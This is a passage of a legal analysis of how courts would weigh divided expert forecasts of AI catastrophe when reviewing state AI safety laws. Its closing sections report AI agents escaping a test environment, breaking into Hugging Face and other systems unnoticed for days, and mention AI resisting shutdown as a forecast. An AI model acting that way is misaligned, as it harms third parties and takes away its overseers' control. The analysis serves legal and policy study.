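Nine days before that hearing, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate laws. One requires companies with revenues above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The other, SB 261, requires companies with revenues above $500 million to report their financial risks from climate change.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, treated reports on emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys as factual commercial speech. She concluded that requiring these reports would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, and she credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). She found that requiring reports on suppliers' and customers'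 emissions would probably fail strict scrutiny, partly because the state had no relevant evidence that those reports reduce emissions.

SB 261 would probably fail strict scrutiny as well. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court objected to making companies predict uncertain events, such as future legislation and lawsuits, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The ruling is preliminary and one judge dissented in part, but a California trial judge would have to take it seriously in a suit over SB 53, whose risk summaries also contain predictions.

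The majority also suggested that California could use less restrictive means than SB 261, such as regulating emissions directly. If courts applied that reasoning to AI, a state that wanted only a report would have an incentive to regulate the models directly instead.

### Suits that do mention catastrophe

On November 12, 2026, four non-profits asked a state court in San Francisco to halt frontier AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the statute that California may use to enforce AB 2013. The plaintiffs have to prove their case, so here uncertainty counts against the people who fear a disaster. *Turner* gives them little help, because no legislature has made the prediction they want the judge to accept. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*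 reported that lawyers already doubted anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

xAI's other suits don't raise the question. It has challenged Colorado's AI Act, as Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, noted, and a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images. In the Minnesota case the judge refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law's signing to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the company was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A developer that wants to stop an AI safety law early therefore has to sue quickly. The first ruling on catastrophe forecasts could easily rest on a few written declarations, with no cross-examination.

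### One record and three laws

Suppose a state legislature has four items in its record. In a survey, half of the published AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. Several hundred prominent people have signed a sentence calling the danger a global priority. An international assessment finds that AI can provide expert-level laboratory instructions and that criminals use AI in cyberattacks, but that experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control. Three professors as distinguished as any of the signatories have testified that an AI catastrophe is a fantasy.

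The legislature then passes one of three laws.

| Law | Likely test | Who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced | Most useful item for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish your own safety framework | Intermediate for the plan; possibly strict for predictions of risk | Probably the developer under the first test, the state under the second | The assessment |
| Obtain approval before release | Rational basis if release is conduct; intermediate if it mixes conduct and speech; strict or harsher if it is mainly speech | Probably the developer under the first two, the state under the third | The assessment's findings on weapons and cyberattacks |
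| Do not let a model give specified answers | Strict, if the answers are protected speech | The state | The assessment's finding on laboratory instructions |

### Publishing a safety framework

Much of the first law regulates conduct, because it requires the developer to make a plan and follow it. Publishing the plan is speech, but states may be able to require some speech of this kind. In a 2024 case about social media companies, which Sokhansanj and Arnold describe, the Ninth Circuit suggested that California could make companies publish their existing moderation policies. The court blocked the California law because the required reports also had to address charged subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. A safety framework resembles an existing policy, except that the state has ordered the company to write it.

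A developer would cite *Sanchez* against any requirement to predict harm. It could add that a terrorist who misuses a model is a third party, like the suppliers whose emissions the court thought too remote. The state would reply that the developer is testing its own product with its own methods, and that the result may be a measurement. A statement that novices completed a laboratory task no faster with the model is close to an emissions figure, while a statement that the next model probably won't cause a catastrophe is much closer to the disclosures SB 261 requires.

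The state also has to explain why the publication is commercial speech. Bernal reasoned that customers use the information to choose a product, but most victims of an engineered plague would never have been customers. The state could also rely on *Sanchez*, where the majority compared emissions reports to "product warnings in capital markets". Investors would care about a disaster that could bankrupt the developer, but this argument fits a publicly traded company better than one with a few private owners.

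The professors' opposition does little to weaken the argument here, because a developer who agrees with them can publish that view. The survey and the signed statement show that concern is widespread, but the assessment adds observed facts about weapons and cyberattacks.

The record contains no evidence that publishing a plan makes anyone safer, and this is probably the developer's best argument. This state has nothing for AI comparable to the studies of emissions reporting that California had in *Sanchez*. Its strongest reply is that outsiders cannot judge a developer's precautions without seeing them. That reply should be enough for the framework itself to survive intermediate scrutiny, though the glyphosate ruling shows that the Ninth Circuit can be strict about disputed science even under *Central Hudson*. A requirement to publish predictions would be at serious risk of being struck down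 in California.

### Approval before release

The outcome for the second law depends almost entirely on whether releasing a model is speech. If a court treats a model as a product, like a drug or an aircraft, it will apply rational-basis review to the law, and the professors' testimony will be nearly irrelevant. The state would need little evidence under *Clover Leaf Creamery*, the milk-container case.

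If release is mainly speech, the approval rule looks like a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. Courts are extremely suspicious of prior restraints. When the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, Justice Potter Stewart voted against it because he could not say that publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A survey in which researchers give catastrophe a 10 percent chance would fall far short of that standard.

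In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Scientists disagreed about whether the article would help anyone build one, but the trial judge, Robert Warren, temporarily blocked it because wrongly ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on whether he was right. A state could cite the decision to argue that severity matters when experts disagree about likelihood. But Warren knew that hydrogen bombs worked, while the legislature's witnesses disagree about whether the AI danger exists.

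A court might well apply intermediate scrutiny, as the judges did in *Corley*, a case about a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targets what the model can do. The assessment would then be valuable evidence on weapons and cyberattacks but weak evidence on loss of control, where it reports a dispute. Neither the extinction survey nor the signed statement identifies which models an official should refuse.

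The state can defend an approval requirement by pointing out that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so a report published after release may come too late. The developer can answer that the law delays millions of harmless uses because of a danger that half the witnesses reject, and that the record doesn't show that officials can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. I expect the second argument to trouble a judge more, because it would hold even if those witnesses were wrong. A state could improve its chances by requiring approval only for models that fail a defined test, setting a deadline for the decision and giving the developer a quick appeal.

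### Forbidden answers

The third law might prohibit a model from explaining how to make a listed pathogen more contagious. Its restriction is the most closely connected to a particular harm, but it probably faces the hardest test because it restricts a model's output based on subject. The state could argue that a chatbot's output isn't speech, a question that *Garcia* left open, or that the First Amendment doesn't protect instructions given to help a known criminal. The second argument would not cover instructions given to a student who asked out of curiosity.

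Under strict scrutiny, the survey and the statement are almost useless as evidence because neither mentions pathogens. The assessment helps, but it also reports uncertainty about how far material barriers still stop would-be attackers. If one of the three professors is a virologist who testifies that textbooks contain the same instructions, the state may have to prove that the model adds something to what textbooks provide. A trial comparing novices using the model with novices using only the internet would be stronger evidence than all four items in the file.

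The state could cite *Holder*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a restriction on speech that might help terrorists, and stress that its list is short and favours no opinion. The developer would cite *Brown* and ask why search engines and libraries may provide what a chatbot may not. It could also show that a model trained to refuse the listed questions refuses legitimate scientists too. A court might uphold a short list backed by a good experiment, but it almost certainly wouldn't uphold a ban on "dangerous biological information" supported by this record alone.

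### Rival approaches to divided forecasts

The most permissive approach is for courts to defer if a reasonable legislature could have believed the forecast. Justice Kennedy took this approach in *Turner II*, and Justice Stevens would have gone further. The law professor Adrian Vermeule made a related argument about government agencies in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015), that under genuine uncertainty an agency may have to make a choice it can't fully justify. A legislature that has to choose between the survey and the professors is in much the same position.

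Under this approach, a legislature that believed the professors instead could prohibit AI companies from publishing "alarmist" warnings about extinction, on the ground that hype misleads investors. Its prediction would be as reasonable as the opposite one, and a court that deferred to both would let whichever side held a majority silence the other. *Turner* avoids this problem by limiting deference to content-neutral laws. The approach is much safer for a duty to keep a safety plan than for a ban on particular answers.

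Other judges want the government to specify how the harm would happen. Justice O'Connor examined each link between cable companies' decisions and viewers' losses in her *Turner II* dissent, and Chief Justice Roberts did something similar with sea-level forecasts in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. This approach works well for sorting the AI record, because experts can test each step from laboratory instructions to an engineered outbreak, but "AI takes over" doesn't include steps they could test.

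Requiring a detailed story of how a disaster would happen can lead a judge to underestimate a danger that could arrive by many routes. If ten independent paths to disaster each had a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10 percent, but a judge who examined the paths separately might dismiss every one as too unlikely. The requirement also favors the side that tells the better story, since each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable.

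A judge could instead weigh the experts' evidence and decide who is right. Justice Breyer relied on a trial judge's findings in *Whole Woman's Health*, where the question was whether a rule already in force helped patients. That method suits questions about the present. In the worked example, equally qualified experts disagree about the future, so the judge may still not know who is right after reading everything. The burden of proof then decides the case, and weighing the evidence has only delayed that result. Weighing is still useful for the factual claims inside a forecast, such as whether the instructions a model gives would work.

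In his separate opinion in the case about Gilbert's signs, Breyer also proposed asking whether a rule harms free speech out of proportion to its aims, so that a heavier burden on speech would need a stronger justification. Cass Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) addresses how to weigh the harms a rule aims to prevent. It argues that regulators should pay special attention to catastrophic harms, even when their probability is unknown, while counting the cost of precautions.

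This proportional approach gives the most sensible results for the three laws. The divided record would support publication, might support a short list of forbidden answers with some better evidence, and would fall well short of supporting a broad licensing system. The approach would also remove the oddity that courts can apply a harder test to a duty to post a plan than to a ban on building a model. Its weakness is that judges can disagree about everything they have to weigh. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), eight justices rejected a proposal to decide which speech the First Amendment protects by weighing its value against its social costs, calling the idea "startling and dangerous". A lawyer could use proportion to explain why a law is narrowly tailored, but could not ask a lower court to replace strict scrutiny with it.

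The last approach is to uphold a law now and expect someone to revisit it later. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave this approach a legal basis in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), a case about emergency rent controls in Washington, when he wrote that a law that depends on an emergency may cease to operate "if the emergency ceases or the facts change". Justice Jackson, in her *Chiles* dissent, relied on legislatures to revisit laws.

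SB 53 has a modest mechanism of this kind, which requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions. That keeps the law aimed at the right companies but doesn't require anyone to review whether the danger is real. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, would force legislators to consider that question. It would suit the approval rule best, because that law would do the most damage if the professors turned out to be right.

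### How a record ages

A court may decide an AI case years after the legislature voted, and the forecasts will be even older. Forecasts about AI can go out of date within months. The expert panel's 2026 prediction about the length of software tasks was nearly out of date before the survey closed. *Turner II* allowed the government to strengthen its record with later evidence. By the same principle, a state can submit new tests of what models can do, and a developer can submit evidence of better safeguards.

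Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a witness could call it speculation that agents would leave a test environment and attack another company on their own initiative. The state can now establish that this has happened without asking a court to defer to a prediction. It could also use the incident to cross-examine a sceptic who testified in 2025 that such an attack could not happen.

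The San Francisco complaint shows how quickly litigants adopt such evidence. Its first paragraph presents the break-in as fact and alleges that OpenAI did not discover it until days later. It also lists other incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. No court has yet tested these allegations. If true, they make it harder to dismiss the break-in as an isolated result of one badly designed test.

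These events don't prove the catastrophic part of the forecast. Nobody has reported that the break-in killed anyone or caused a billion dollars in damage, and people regained control of the agents. A sceptic who said that AI would cause manageable security incidents could claim to have been right. It is still a prediction that AI will go from breaking into a website to disabling a power grid, or to resisting every attempt at shutdown.

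Years without a disaster are also only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that the worried experts are right, with a 10 percent chance of disaster each year, or that the sceptics are, with a 1 percent chance. After one year without a disaster, the judge should still give the worried experts about a 48 percent chance of being right. After five such years, the figure would be about 38 percent. Both groups expected most years to pass without a disaster, so such years do little to show which group is right. If AI is also becoming more capable, the early years are even weaker evidence. A disaster in the first year would raise the figure from 50 to about 91 percent, but the purpose of the law was to prevent that disaster.

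A legislature that promises to revisit its law should therefore say what evidence it will look for, because the absence of a catastrophe won't resolve much of the disagreement. It could ask whether novices get further with a new model's help, how often agents escape their test environments, and how long developers take to notice the escapes. The answers can change within a year, and some could come from incident reports.

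California, New York and Illinois all passed their laws before the break-in, so their legislators never considered it. They could remove most of the doubt about whether it counts by holding new hearings and re-enacting the laws with updated findings. Congress has not yet voted, so its record can include the break-in from the start.
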